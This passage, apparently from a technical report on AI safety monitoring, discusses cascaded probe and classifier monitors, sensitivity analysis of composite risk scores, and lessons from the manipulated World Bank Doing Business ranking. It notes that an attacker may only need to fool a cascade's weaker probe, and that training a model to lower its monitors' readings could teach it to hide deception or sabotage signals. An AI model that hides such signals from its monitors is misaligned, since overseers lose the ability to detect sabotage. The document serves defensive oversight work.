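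How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is 32%. The cascade without a probe had a lower refusal rate than the new system.

Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds. A score below the lower one counts as harmless, and a score above the upper one counts as an attack. If the score falls between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped.

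### Why a probe and a text classifier combine well

Kramár and colleagues' results for the probe and Flash show how differently the two can fail:

| Error rate (%) | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Misses known jailbreaks | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Misses long attacks | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Misses multi-turn attacks | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Misses attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| Flags short harmless security questions | 6.71 | 14.09 |
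| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weighted test error | 2.64 | 2.04 |

Flash has the lower overall error, but the probe is better on three of these six kinds of prompt. A system that could identify when each one is more accurate would have a lower error than either alone.

Averaging two scores helps for a similar reason. Two monitors whose errors correlate at 0.9 count as only 1.05 independent monitors under the formula for the effective number of signals, while two that correlate at 0.4 count as 1.43. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier reduced successful attacks much more than adding a second text classifier did. The researchers tuned the weights on the test data, which makes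 every combination look slightly too good, but equal weights worked almost as well.

McKenzie and colleagues found that combining their probe with even a one-billion-parameter text classifier improved the results, although the classifier alone did worse than the probe. They escalated the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, which may not work in practice. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell among the uncertain cases. In real traffic, high-stakes conversations are presumably much rarer, so the median conversation would be an ordinary one. It would be better to escalate conversations whose scores are close to the alarm threshold.

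A low-compute monitor that screens conversations for a high-compute classifier can improve accuracy even if the system then discards the monitor's score. Suppose the classifier alone catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. The monitor is a probe whose errors are unrelated to the classifier's, and it passes on 98% of the harmful conversations and half of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 88 harmful conversations and raise 5 false alarms instead of 10. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a small gain of this kind and suspected that unrelated errors caused it.

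More elaborate cascades adapt to each case. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds one inside a single probe. It starts with an ordinary linear score and stops if the probability is clearly high or low. Otherwise, it adds terms for pairs of numbers in the activation, then for larger groups. This was nearly as accurate as the full calculation and used little more compute on average than a linear probe. But every stage uses the same activations, so the stages probably share more errors than a probe and a separate text classifier would. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that learns which classifier to consult next and when to stop. It uses more compute on prompts where the classifiers disagree, and it was more accurate than standard cascades for the amount of compute used.

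### Harmful cases that never reach the second monitor

In a cascade, the compute-intensive classifier can't correct a harmful case that the probe lets through. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may only have to fool the weaker monitor, and they hadn't tested their own cascades against people trying to do this. Anthropic tested its cascade with over 1,700 hours of such attacks.

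The developer should therefore certify the false positive rate of the whole cascade, measured per unit that one alarm covers, and separately certify the share of harmful cases that the probe fails to escalate. The minimum sample for the probe is still 59 independent harmful cases. If the probe escalates all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of similar cases. New attacks may not be similar, so the developer should also send the expensive classifier a small random share of the conversations that the probe passed as harmless.

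## Testing whether the conclusion survives other reasonable choices

Changing the scale, weight or combining rule is enough to reverse the order of P and Q. But a developer who tries one change at a time doesn't learn how often each order holds across all reasonable combinations of choices, or which choice matters most. They can also miss a reversal that happens only when two choices change together.

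To deal with this, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed combining uncertainty analysis with sensitivity analysis. All three later helped to write the OECD manual, which sets out the procedure in detail:

1. List every choice that a reasonable person could have made differently.
2. Give each choice a set of options or a range, and say how likely each option is.
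3. Pick one option for every choice at random, recompute the score and record the conclusion.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often each conclusion appears.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice.

The first four steps are the uncertainty analysis and the fifth is the sensitivity analysis. The manual applies this to the Technology Achievement Index. Each recomputation uses one of three normalisation options, one of three combining rules, one of three weighting methods and one of 20 experts, and may leave out one of the eight indicators. The ranks of 23 countries moved by almost three places on average, and countries in the middle of the table generally moved the most.

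### How much each choice matters

Let Y be the result of one recomputation, such as a country's rank, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices, such as the combining rule. E stands for the average and V for the variance. The *first-order index* is the share of the variance in Y that a choice explains by itself:

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

To calculate it, we hold the choice at one option and average Y over all the other choices. We do the same for every other option, then divide the variance of these averages by the total variance.

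The *total-effect index* also includes what the choice does in combination with others:

Tᵢ = E(V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

This time, we hold all the other choices fixed, measure how much Y varies when only Xᵢ changes, and average that variance over all the settings of the other choices. Statisticians call both measures *Sobol' indices*, and the difference between them is the choice's *interaction* with the others.

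A developer who can settle only one choice should pick the one with the highest first-order index. Before disregarding a choice, the developer should check that its total-effect index is close to zero.

The manual calculates both indices for the average shift in countries' ranks, first with the combining rule left open and then with the rule fixed as a weighted average:

| Choice | First-order, rule open | Total effect, rule open | First-order, rule fixed | Total effect, rule fixed |
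|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.245 | 0.425 | – | – |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Filling in missing data | – | – | 0.001 | 0.005 |

When the aggregation rule is allowed to vary, the first-order indices add up to only 0.50, so half of the variation comes from combinations of choices. The weighting method has a first-order index of 0.038 but a total effect of 0.327, so it matters mostly in combination with other choices. The Netherlands, for example, does well when the geometric mean is used with weights from budget allocation, and badly when the pairwise rule is used with weights from the analytic hierarchy process.

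The ranking became much more stable once the manual fixed the combining rule, but the second test also covered 72 countries instead of 23, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. The manual concludes that index builders should agree on a combining rule first. It also concludes that normalisation is unlikely to affect the ranks while the weights are uncertain, but this is wrong for P and Q.

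The calculation needs about n(k + 2) recomputations for k choices, where n is between a few hundred and a few thousand. With five choices and n = 1,000, that is 7,000 recomputations, which should take very little time if the developer has saved the signals. Choices about pooling or probe training take longer to test because the developer has to go back to the token-by-token readings or the activations.

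### P and Q under every possible set of weights

For P and Q, we can work out the answer exactly if the score is always a weighted average and only the weights and the scale vary. Suppose the four weights are non-negative and add up to one, with all such sets of weights equally likely, and the scale is equally likely to be z-scores or min-max.

On z-scores, P minus Q is −1 on the deception probe, 5 on the sabotage-related feature, −1 on loss of attention and −2 on evaluation awareness. The share of weights that make P look worse follows in four steps:

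1. Draw four independent numbers E₁ to E₄ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and divide each by their total. The results are weights drawn uniformly from all the allowed sets.
2. P looks worse when its weighted lead on the feature exceeds Q's weighted leads on the rest. The total cancels out, which leaves 5E₂ > E₁ + E₃ + 2E₄.
3. An exponential variable exceeds any value t with probability e^−t. For given values of the other three, P therefore looks worse with probability e^−(E₁ + E₃ + 2E₄)/5.
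4. The average of e^−cE is 1/(1 + c). The three variables are independent, so their averages multiply: 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/7 = 125/252, or 49.6%.

On the min-max scale, the differences are −0.10, 0.20, −0.10 and −0.20, so P looks worse when E₂ > E₁/2 + E₃/2 + E₄. The same steps give a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9, or 22.2%. If the two scales are equally likely, P looks worse in 35.9% of draws.

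The min-max condition is stricter than the z-score condition, so any weights that make P look worse on min-max also do so on z-scores. This leaves three kinds of weights:

| Share of weight sets | Looks worse on z-scores | Looks worse on min-max |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | P | P |
| 27.4% | P | Q |
| 50.4% | Q | Q |

To compute the Sobol' indices, let the verdict Y be 1 when P looks worse and 0 when Q does. The variance of Y is 0.359 × 0.641 = 0.230.

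The average verdict is 0.496 with z-scores and 0.222 with min-max scaling. With both scales equally likely, the variance of these averages is the square of half the gap between them, 0.137² = 0.019. Dividing this by the verdict's total variance, 0.230, gives a first-order index of 0.08 for the choice of scale.

For the weights, the average verdict is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the row of the table. The average of the squares is 0.222 × 1 + 0.274 × 0.25 = 0.291. Subtracting 0.129, the square of the overall average, leaves a variance of 0.162, and the first-order index is 0.70.

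The remaining 0.22 is the interaction between the weights and the scale, so the total effect is 0.92 for the weights and 0.30 for the scale. The developer should settle the weights first but can't ignore the scale, because changing it changes the verdict for more than a quarter of all weight sets, including equal weights. Because the sabotage-related feature has a long tail, switching from z-scores to min-max has the same effect as cutting its weight by 60% relative to the other signals.

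Q looks worse in 64.1% of draws. This figure is a share of scoring methods, so it depends on which methods are on the list and isn't the probability that Q is more dangerous. If evaluation awareness is left out of the score, P looks worse in most draws (56.9% overall, from 25/36 on z-scores and 4/9 on min-max). If a coin toss decides whether to include it, P looks worse in 46.4%. The table of readings doesn't support ranking either checkpoint above the other.

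### What would settle the order

Better information about the sabotage-related feature would help most. On z-scores, P looks worse whenever this feature has more than 2/7 of the weight, and Q looks worse whenever it has less than 1/6, however the developer divides the rest. On min-max, those thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3. The overseers could therefore settle which looks worse on both scales by agreeing that the feature should get more than half of the weight or less than a sixth.

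They would need evidence for that, such as labelled conversations showing how often sabotage occurs when the feature reads about 12 and how often deception occurs when the deception probe reads about 2. If the rates are, say, 40% and 1%, and the harms are similar, P is clearly the greater concern. If both rates are 1%, P's high reading gives little reason to treat it as the greater concern. Such conversations may be too rare in ordinary use, so the developer might give both checkpoints tasks with a chance to sabotage something and count how often they take it.

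### How often a conclusion has to hold

The developer also needs a standard for calling a conclusion stable, preferably one chosen before running the test. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, suggests that a company should file evidence with a regulator only if the most common conclusion accounts for at least a set share of all defensible analyses. The lowest share Mahale considers is 80%, and "Q looks worse" accounts for only 64.1%.

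Mahale applied the rule to *circuits*, the sets of connections between attention heads and other components that supposedly produce a given behaviour. The test used GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale varied seven choices in how software searches for a circuit, such as how to switch a component off and how to measure the effect, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a usable circuit, and a fixed program turned each of these into a short statement about how the model works.

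Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was that it came mainly from late layers. The most influential choice was the measure of effect, but analyses that used the same measure still disagreed 59.4% of the time. Changing the random seed, which selected the test sentences, made almost no difference.

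The 73.2% disagreement rate probably overstates the problem, because the analyses selected circuits of very different sizes and the statement mentioned size. When the circuits were the same size and the statement left size out, the rate fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38% of the time, so the selected circuits contain some information. The result also covers only one model and one task.

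Mahale found that the choice that mattered most for the statement explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, while the method of switching components off mattered a great deal for size but little for the statement. A developer should therefore run any sensitivity analysis on the conclusion the overseer will act on, not on an intermediate number such as a single signal or the raw score.

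### Measurement error

The calculation so far treats the eight readings for P and Q as exact. In practice, they depend on which conversations the developer happened to test, which version of each probe came out of training, and small numerical differences between runs. More data and repeated runs can reduce this kind of error, but they can't determine how much weight to give deception.

Sampling error is the easiest to estimate. Suppose each reading is an average over n conversations, readings from single conversations vary by one benign standard deviation, and all the errors are independent. The difference between P's and Q's average z-scores then has a standard error of √(1/(2n)). With 10 conversations this is 0.22, and if P's true lead is 0.25, a new sample would put Q ahead about 13% of the time. With 100 conversations the standard error is 0.07, and a new sample would be very unlikely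 to put Q ahead. The developer could then truthfully report that P's lead is statistically significant, even though Q would be ahead under half of all possible weights.

Those assumptions are optimistic for a feature with a long tail, so the *bootstrap* is safer. It draws whole conversations at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes both scores each time.

The random seed used in training seems to matter little for simple probes. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes training a logistic-regression probe with three different seeds to detect when a model encodes its output. The AUROC varied by at most 0.006, and the probes had almost identical directions. This is expected, because standard logistic regression has a single best solution. Probes built from neural networks can vary more, as some of the Gemini probes did.

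The training examples are a much larger source of variation. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* learn to tell whether a model was instructed to be honest or deceptive while it repeats the same factual statements. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma-2-9B and split the variance in AUROC among four choices, much as a first-order index does. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

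On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard wording gave an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while wording about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. The deception readings for P and Q could depend just as heavily on a sentence someone wrote in a few minutes. The wording should be listed with the weights as an uncertain choice, because averaging over more conversations won't remove its effect. The low figure for tokens doesn't show that pooling is harmless, since the probes tested took the mean over each selection, never the maximum.

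### When the same probe gives two answers

Numerical differences arise even if the model, probe and prompt stay the same, because computers round the results of their arithmetic. The rounding can depend on how many texts they process together (the *batch size*) and how many digits they keep (the *precision*). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and spam messages, and checked how often a probe's classification of the same example changed when the batch size or precision changed.

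| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed (%) | Model wrote the same text (%) | Model wrote different text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 | 0.31 |

When rounding changes a verdict, it usually does so by changing which token the model writes next when two candidates are nearly tied, so the probe scores a different text. In a common 16-bit format, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of examples, and by the 20th token a quarter of the examples had diverged. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

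At the 20th token, rounding changed 2.76% of verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.31 points, because it corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. Rounding is therefore unlikely to bias a comparison of averages over many conversations, but it can determine whether a borderline conversation is reviewed.

These tasks were easier than most safety monitoring, and Khatri expects probes with strict alarm thresholds to be more sensitive. The batches held at most 16 texts, fewer than many commercial systems use, and the study didn't measure the effect of training seeds. Gemma-3-4B also failed completely in a different 16-bit format. It produced values too large for the format, and the readings at the later layers came out as "not a number".

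A developer can remove most of the variation by saving the generated text and running the model over it again with fixed settings before taking readings. If P and Q write their own answers, the developer should also run each checkpoint several times and include the differences between runs in the error estimate. Reporting two ranges helps, one with the scoring method fixed, which covers only measurement error, and one that also varies the method.

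### Two country indices

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistical audit that recomputed the ranking of 135 countries in 47 ways. The audit tried every combination of seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean, then added five methods based on ranks. The index normally gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the work of civil society.

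Countries in the middle of the ranking moved the most. Switching between linear normalisation methods made little difference. Using equal weights had a larger effect, and using the geometric mean had the largest, especially when combined with equal weights, because many countries score zero on some indicators.

However, the published ranges of ranks use only the 15 models with linear normalisation and arithmetic means, which leaves out the geometric mean and all the rank-based methods. They also drop each country's highest and lowest rank. Even so, South Africa, ranked 77th, ranges from 48th to 79th, and China, ranked 42nd, ranges from 40th to 72nd. Adeleke and colleagues argue that the remaining models fit the design of the index. This is reasonable if good policy should make up for weak civil society, and the OECD manual fixes the combining rule in its second test for a similar reason.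 But a reader who sees only the published ranges won't learn that they exclude the choice with the largest effect.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. The score is an average of six categories, each weighted 15% or 20%. When Rost moved the two largest weights by five percentage points, the new rankings correlated with the original at above 0.99, and at most two jurisdictions moved between the index's five tiers, which range from "unprepared" to "well prepared". Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995, but they barely differ from the original weights, since no weight changes by more than 3.3 percentage points.

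In a more demanding test, Rost gave two categories 30% each and the other four 10% each. The correlation was still 0.957, but ten of the 31 jurisdictions changed tier. So a correlation across a whole ranking can stay high even when many of the conclusions people would act on change.

The six categories also rise and fall together, and one underlying factor explains 70.7% of their variance, so any sensible weights will give similar rankings. By contrast, the ranking of checkpoints P and Q depends on the weights, because some signals are worse for P and others are worse for Q.

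Measurement error is the larger problem for this index. Language models produced the initial scores, and when Rost repeated the scoring, jurisdictions' totals varied with an average standard deviation of 4.4 points. The Netherlands' total ranged from 30 to 50. Only five points separate the top four jurisdictions, so their order means little even if it stays the same under new weights. Rost therefore advises readers to rely on the tiers rather than exact ranks.

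### How wide the ranges should be

Any score can pass a robustness test if the developer varies the choices little enough. The table below shows the results of repeating the exact calculation for P and Q with a minimum weight for every signal.

| Minimum weight per signal | P looks worse, z-scores | P looks worse, min-max | First-order index, weights | First-order index, scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
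| 0% | 49.6% | 22.2% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 12.5% | 57.4% | 9.4% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 18.75% | 75.4% | 0.3% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 22.5% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

With a minimum of 22.5%, a developer using z-scores could report that P looks worse under every set of weights tested, while one using min-max could report the same about Q. The share of variance explained by the weights also falls from 70% in the first row to zero in the last. Sobol' indices depend on the ranges the developer chose as much as on the score itself, so a report should always give the indices and ranges together.

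Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, avoid choosing a single range. They start from the developer's weights and mix in a share ε of any other weights at all, then find the largest ε at which the order still can't reverse:

ε = A / (A + B)

Here A is the lead under the original weights, and B is the largest lead the other side could have under any weights. On z-scores with equal weights, P leads by 0.25, and Q could lead by 2 if evaluation awareness had all the weight, so the result is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2) = 0.11. On min-max, Q leads by 0.05 and P could lead by 0.20, so the result is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. Both results are low on a scale from 0 to 1.

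One checkpoint ranks at least as high as another under every set of weights only if its readings are at least as high on every signal. Rescaling the signals can't reverse that ranking either, provided each signal's readings stay in the same order. This is the most convincing result a comparison can have, and it requires no judgement about weights. Foster and colleagues found that a significant proportion of country comparisons in the Human Development Index met this standard, but many comparisons among the top ten countries were much less robust.

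The range of weights can also be too wide. Few people would defend giving 97% of the weight to loss of attention, yet in the first row of the table this counts as no less reasonable than equal weights. If such extremes are included, hardly any close comparison will pass the test, and overseers may start to ignore it. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, propose keeping each component's weight between an agreed minimum and maximum.

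For a safety score, the developer could ask each overseer for these limits before anyone sees the readings, and test the widest range that any of them would defend. Suppose they all want to give the sabotage-related feature between 30% and 40% of the weight. With z-scores, P then looks worse whatever the other weights are. With min-max scaling, the order could still depend on the weights, so the overseers would also have to agree on a scale.

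## Reporting the score and keeping it reliable

After these tests, the developer has eight readings for P and Q, several possible scores, and a ranking that depends on how much weight sabotage gets. The overseers will probably see only one page, so someone has to decide what goes on it and then protect the score from people who want a different result.

### A dashboard for AI risk

The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that EuroSafeAI released in September 2026, is the closest thing to a tested design for such a page. It combines behavioural benchmarks rather than internal signals, but its designers also had to summarise many results for readers who won't check them all.

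According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, EuroSafeAI took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them into four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. It gave the items to 18 models, in several rewordings and in invented work settings that put some pressure on the models to comply. Higher scores mean greater safety. Results on the original wording don't count, because the models may have seen it in training.

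Users can switch between an average over all the rewritten versions of each item and a "worst case", which averages only the model's lowest score on each item. Switching to the worst case lowered every model's score, by between 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B). It also showed differences between models with similar averages, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, which both averaged about 72.4 but had worst-case scores of 35.8 and 50.3.

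How far a model's worst-case score falls below its average depends on how consistent the model is. Suppose a model scores 100 for each refusal and 0 otherwise, and it fails 10% of the time on each of five versions of a request. Its average is 90. If the failures are independent, it refuses all five versions of about 59% of requests (0.9^5), so its worst-case score is 59. If it fails on all five versions of the same 10% of requests, its worst-case score is also 90. The worst case is more relevant to an attacker, who can keep rewording a request, and the average is more relevant to ordinary users.

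Faulty rewordings may explain some of the fall. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the items about manipulation did. A single rewording that changes the request can determine an item's lowest score but shifts its average only a little.

The label "worst case" could also mislead, because the score still averages over items. A model that gave full instructions for one terrible weapon and refused everything else would score very well. An overseer of internal signals should therefore see the single highest reading.

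The categories rest on very different amounts of evidence. The dashboard lists eleven sets of questions under manipulation but only one under loss of control, a set of forced-choice questions about matters such as whether the model wants power. The published overall scores match a simple average of the four category scores. For example, Anthropic's 85.7, 73.3, 75.4 and 59.8 average to its overall 73.5, allowing for rounding. The loss-of-control set therefore has 25% of the weight, and each manipulation set has about 2.3%. A 20-point fall on the loss-of-control set would lower a company's overall score by 5 points, while the same fall on one manipulation set would lower it by less than half a point.

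### What readers said they understood

EuroSafeAI asked a convenience sample of 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many gave a 4 or 5.

| Statement | People who agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell whether I am seeing an average or a worst case | 17 |
| The dashboard encourages me to check how other settings change the ranking | 15 |
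| I understand how choosing the average or the worst case can change what a ranking means | 14 |
| I can read the grades without relying on colour alone | 13 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show that a company is "safe" | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

At least ten people thought they knew what the score represented but were not confident about what it didn't represent. Such readers may rely on a good score for something it never covered.

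These answers measure how well people believed they understood the dashboard. The survey didn't test their understanding or compare the dashboard with another layout, so it can't show whether the design helped. A developer could quite easily run a better test by giving half of the overseers only a score for Q and the other half a full page, then asking both groups questions such as "does this result rule out sabotage?"

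The survey also doesn't show whether grades or colours changed anyone's judgement. There is some reason to be careful with them, because bands exaggerate some small differences in score and hide some larger ones. The dashboard has fifteen grades from F− to A+, and the published figures fit equal bands of about 6.7 points. Anthropic's score of 73.3 for cyberattacks gets a B, while its 73.4 on one of the benchmarks in that category gets a B+. OpenAI's overall score of 67.5 also gets a B, although it is almost six points below 73.3. If a score's range crosses a boundary, the developer should print both grades.

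### The capability slider

A model that is willing to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is good at the task. EuroSafeAI lets users account for this with a slider, which sets w in the following formula:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score and c is its capability, taken from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Only safety counts at w = 0 and only capability counts at w = 1, where the least capable model gets the best score however willing it is to cause harm.

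Suppose model A has a safety score of 90 and a capability of 65, and model B has 60 and 20.

| w | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | A |
| 0.5 | √(90 × 35) = 56.1 | √(60 × 80) = 69.3 | B |
| 1 | 35 | 80 | B |

The order reverses at w = 0.33. Because high scores are good here, the geometric mean correctly penalizes low ones. Even a very weak model gets a total near zero if its safety score is near zero, unless w is close to 1.

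The slider shows readers that the ranking depends on a judgement, which a fixed score would hide. But they still have to move it to find where the order changes, and they can't see which settings are sensible. Marking the break-even point on the slider would help. For P and Q with all four signals, a slider for the weight of the sabotage-related feature would need two marks, at 0.21 for z-scores and 0.40 for min-max. P looks worse on both scales above 0.40, Q looks worse on both below 0.21, and between the marks the ranking depends on the scale.

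### A report on P and Q

A page for the overseers might look like this. The score leaves out evaluation awareness and weights the other three signals equally. Readings are in benign standard deviations unless the table gives other units.

**Question:** Which checkpoint shows stronger internal signs of deception or sabotage?

**Answer:** Cannot say. P looks worse in 57% of the combinations of weights and scales tested, and the standard set beforehand was 80%.

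| Entry | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score, version 2 (mean z-score) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Range over all possible weights | 0 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
| Same signals on the min-max scale | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Deception probe | 1 | 2 |
| Sabotage-related feature | 5 | 0 |
| Loss of attention to safety instructions | 0 | 1 |
| Highest signal in its own units | Sabotage-related feature, 12 (benign mean 2, maximum 50) | Deception probe, 2 (benign mean 0, maximum 6) |
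| Evaluation awareness (not in the score) | 0 | 2 |
| Missing readings | None | None |
| Not yet measured | How many benign conversations reach 12 on the feature | How often the feature misses real sabotage |
| What the score covers | One checkpoint, over the shared test conversations | The same |
| Alarm | No threshold set | No threshold set |
| Next step | Read the text where the feature was highest | Repeat the tests in a more realistic setting |

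**What the score does not show:** whether either checkpoint is safe, or how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

The page lists the components below the score because two checkpoints with the same score may need different responses. An overseer who saw only the scores, 2.0 for P and 1.0 for Q, would probably investigate P and release Q. The components suggest a specific check for each, and Q should have its check before anyone releases it.

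The range in the table covers only the choice of weights. The developer should add a second range for measurement error, which requires readings from individual conversations.

The row for missing readings should appear even when nothing is missing. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a complete set of signals from one with an unreported gap. If a reading is missing, the row should list which values of that reading would change the answer.

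The alarm entry should give the threshold, the false positive rate and the alarm unit, since the rate means little without the unit. The page for checkpoints P and Q has none of these because the developer hasn't set a threshold. It should still include the entry, since leaving it out might suggest that both checkpoints had passed a threshold.

"Cannot say" needs rules for when to use it, or people under pressure will avoid it. The developer could agree to use it whenever fewer than the agreed share of reasonable methods support the leading answer, a plausible value for a missing reading would reverse the order, or there are too few harmless cases to certify a threshold, as happened in Gao's test on web tasks.

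The overseers also have to decide in advance what happens when the result is "cannot say". If the release goes ahead, a developer in a hurry has a reason to collect less evidence. It would be safer to make the release wait until someone has carried out the next steps on the page. Close comparisons are common, so this rule would delay many releases. Limiting it to comparisons that affect a decision would reduce the delays.

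### How the World Bank's ranking went wrong

Once a score affects a release, some people will want it to be lower. The World Bank, which lends to governments, had this problem with *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy their rules make it to run a company. By 2019 the ranking covered 190 countries and 41 indicators. It used about 490,000 data points a year, according to the bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*. The bank scaled each indicator from 0 to 100, averaged the indicators into ten topics, and averaged the topics, with equal weights at both stages.

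*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how China's position in the ranking changed shortly before the 2018 edition came out in October 2017. China had ranked 78th the year before, and its officials had repeatedly told the bank that this didn't reflect their reforms. The bank was seeking more capital from its member countries at the time. The finished draft put China at 85th.

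1. Staff first simulated other methods. Adding Hong Kong's data would have raised China to 70th, but management rejected this for political reasons.
2. They then considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two. This would have raised other countries as well, so they dropped it.
3. Finally, they looked for single data points that someone could reasonably question, and changed three. China's score rose by nearly one point, which was enough to return it to 78th.

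One of the three changes concerned a law that only China had, so it affected no other country's data, which made it much easier to get away with than a change of method. An AI developer could do something similar by dismissing one awkward reading as a fault. If it dismissed the sabotage-related feature this way, P would average 0.5 on its other two signals, half of Q's score.

A defensible change to a scoring method can also be a problem. While the bank was preparing the 2020 edition, a director learned that a planned change to one indicator would lower Azerbaijan's score, and he introduced the change within weeks instead of waiting for a later edition. He maintained that the new method was more accurate. Staff told Machen and colleagues that the timing broke the bank's policy, but none of them could produce a written rule against it.

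After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the World Bank paused the next edition of the ranking. It ended the ranking in September 2021, following a series of reviews and audits (World Bank, 2021).

### Choosing the method before seeing the result

A developer can get a convenient safety score without altering any data, because there are many reasonable formulas to choose from. If only a quarter of them make a new checkpoint look better than the old one, a developer who tries ten at random has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of finding at least one that does, and can then describe that formula truthfully.

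The best way to keep the score reliable is to set the formula, the veto limits and the rules for discarding readings before anyone reads the new checkpoint's signals. If someone finds a real error afterwards, the developer should correct it and publish the score with and without the correction. A log of every version tried would also help, since readers should trust the first formula more than one chosen after ten others.

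Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits, access to the data for researchers, and a ban on sharing rankings outside the team before they are final. These would all suit a safety score. Their suggestion that senior managers approve changes to the method seems less reliable, because in 2017 the pressure came from senior officials. The person who approves a change to a safety score shouldn't be responsible for the release date.

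The bank also sold advice to some of the countries it ranked, so it had an interest in showing that their rankings had improved. An AI company that scores its own models has a more direct conflict of interest. Pressure for a better score can affect the model as well as the formula, since training a model to lower its monitors' readings may teach it to hide the signals without changing its behaviour.

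Publishing no total would remove the most tempting target. In an external review also titled *Doing Business*, a panel of economists recommended that the World Bank keep the separate indicators but drop the overall index and the rankings, whose weights they considered arbitrary (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). Reviews in 2008 and 2013 had raised similar concerns. The bank's management had replied that the report would lose influence without rankings, and that someone else would produce them anyway.

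The second prediction came true. The bank's replacement, Business Ready, reports three broad scores and ten topic scores for each country. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* averages the scores from the first edition and prints its own top ten. Even the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) averages the three broad scores in charts that compare them with income and productivity. If overseers get only a list of signals for P and Q, some will probably average the signals in their heads. A developer who withholds the total should at least explain why a plain average would mislead.

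### When the formula changes

A safety score will need new versions as developers find better probes and drop poor ones. Suppose version 1 includes evaluation awareness and version 2 leaves it out. P's score rises from 1.50 to 2.00 and Q's falls from 1.25 to 1.00, although neither checkpoint has changed. A chart that joined the two versions with a line would make P appear to get worse and Q appear to get better.

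This happened repeatedly with *Doing Business*. Alfaro and colleagues count nine revisions of the method for the tax indicator alone. In 2018 the bank's chief economist complained that changes in method, not reforms, were making the rankings volatile. The bank sometimes couldn't recalculate earlier years because it hadn't collected the data the new method needed.

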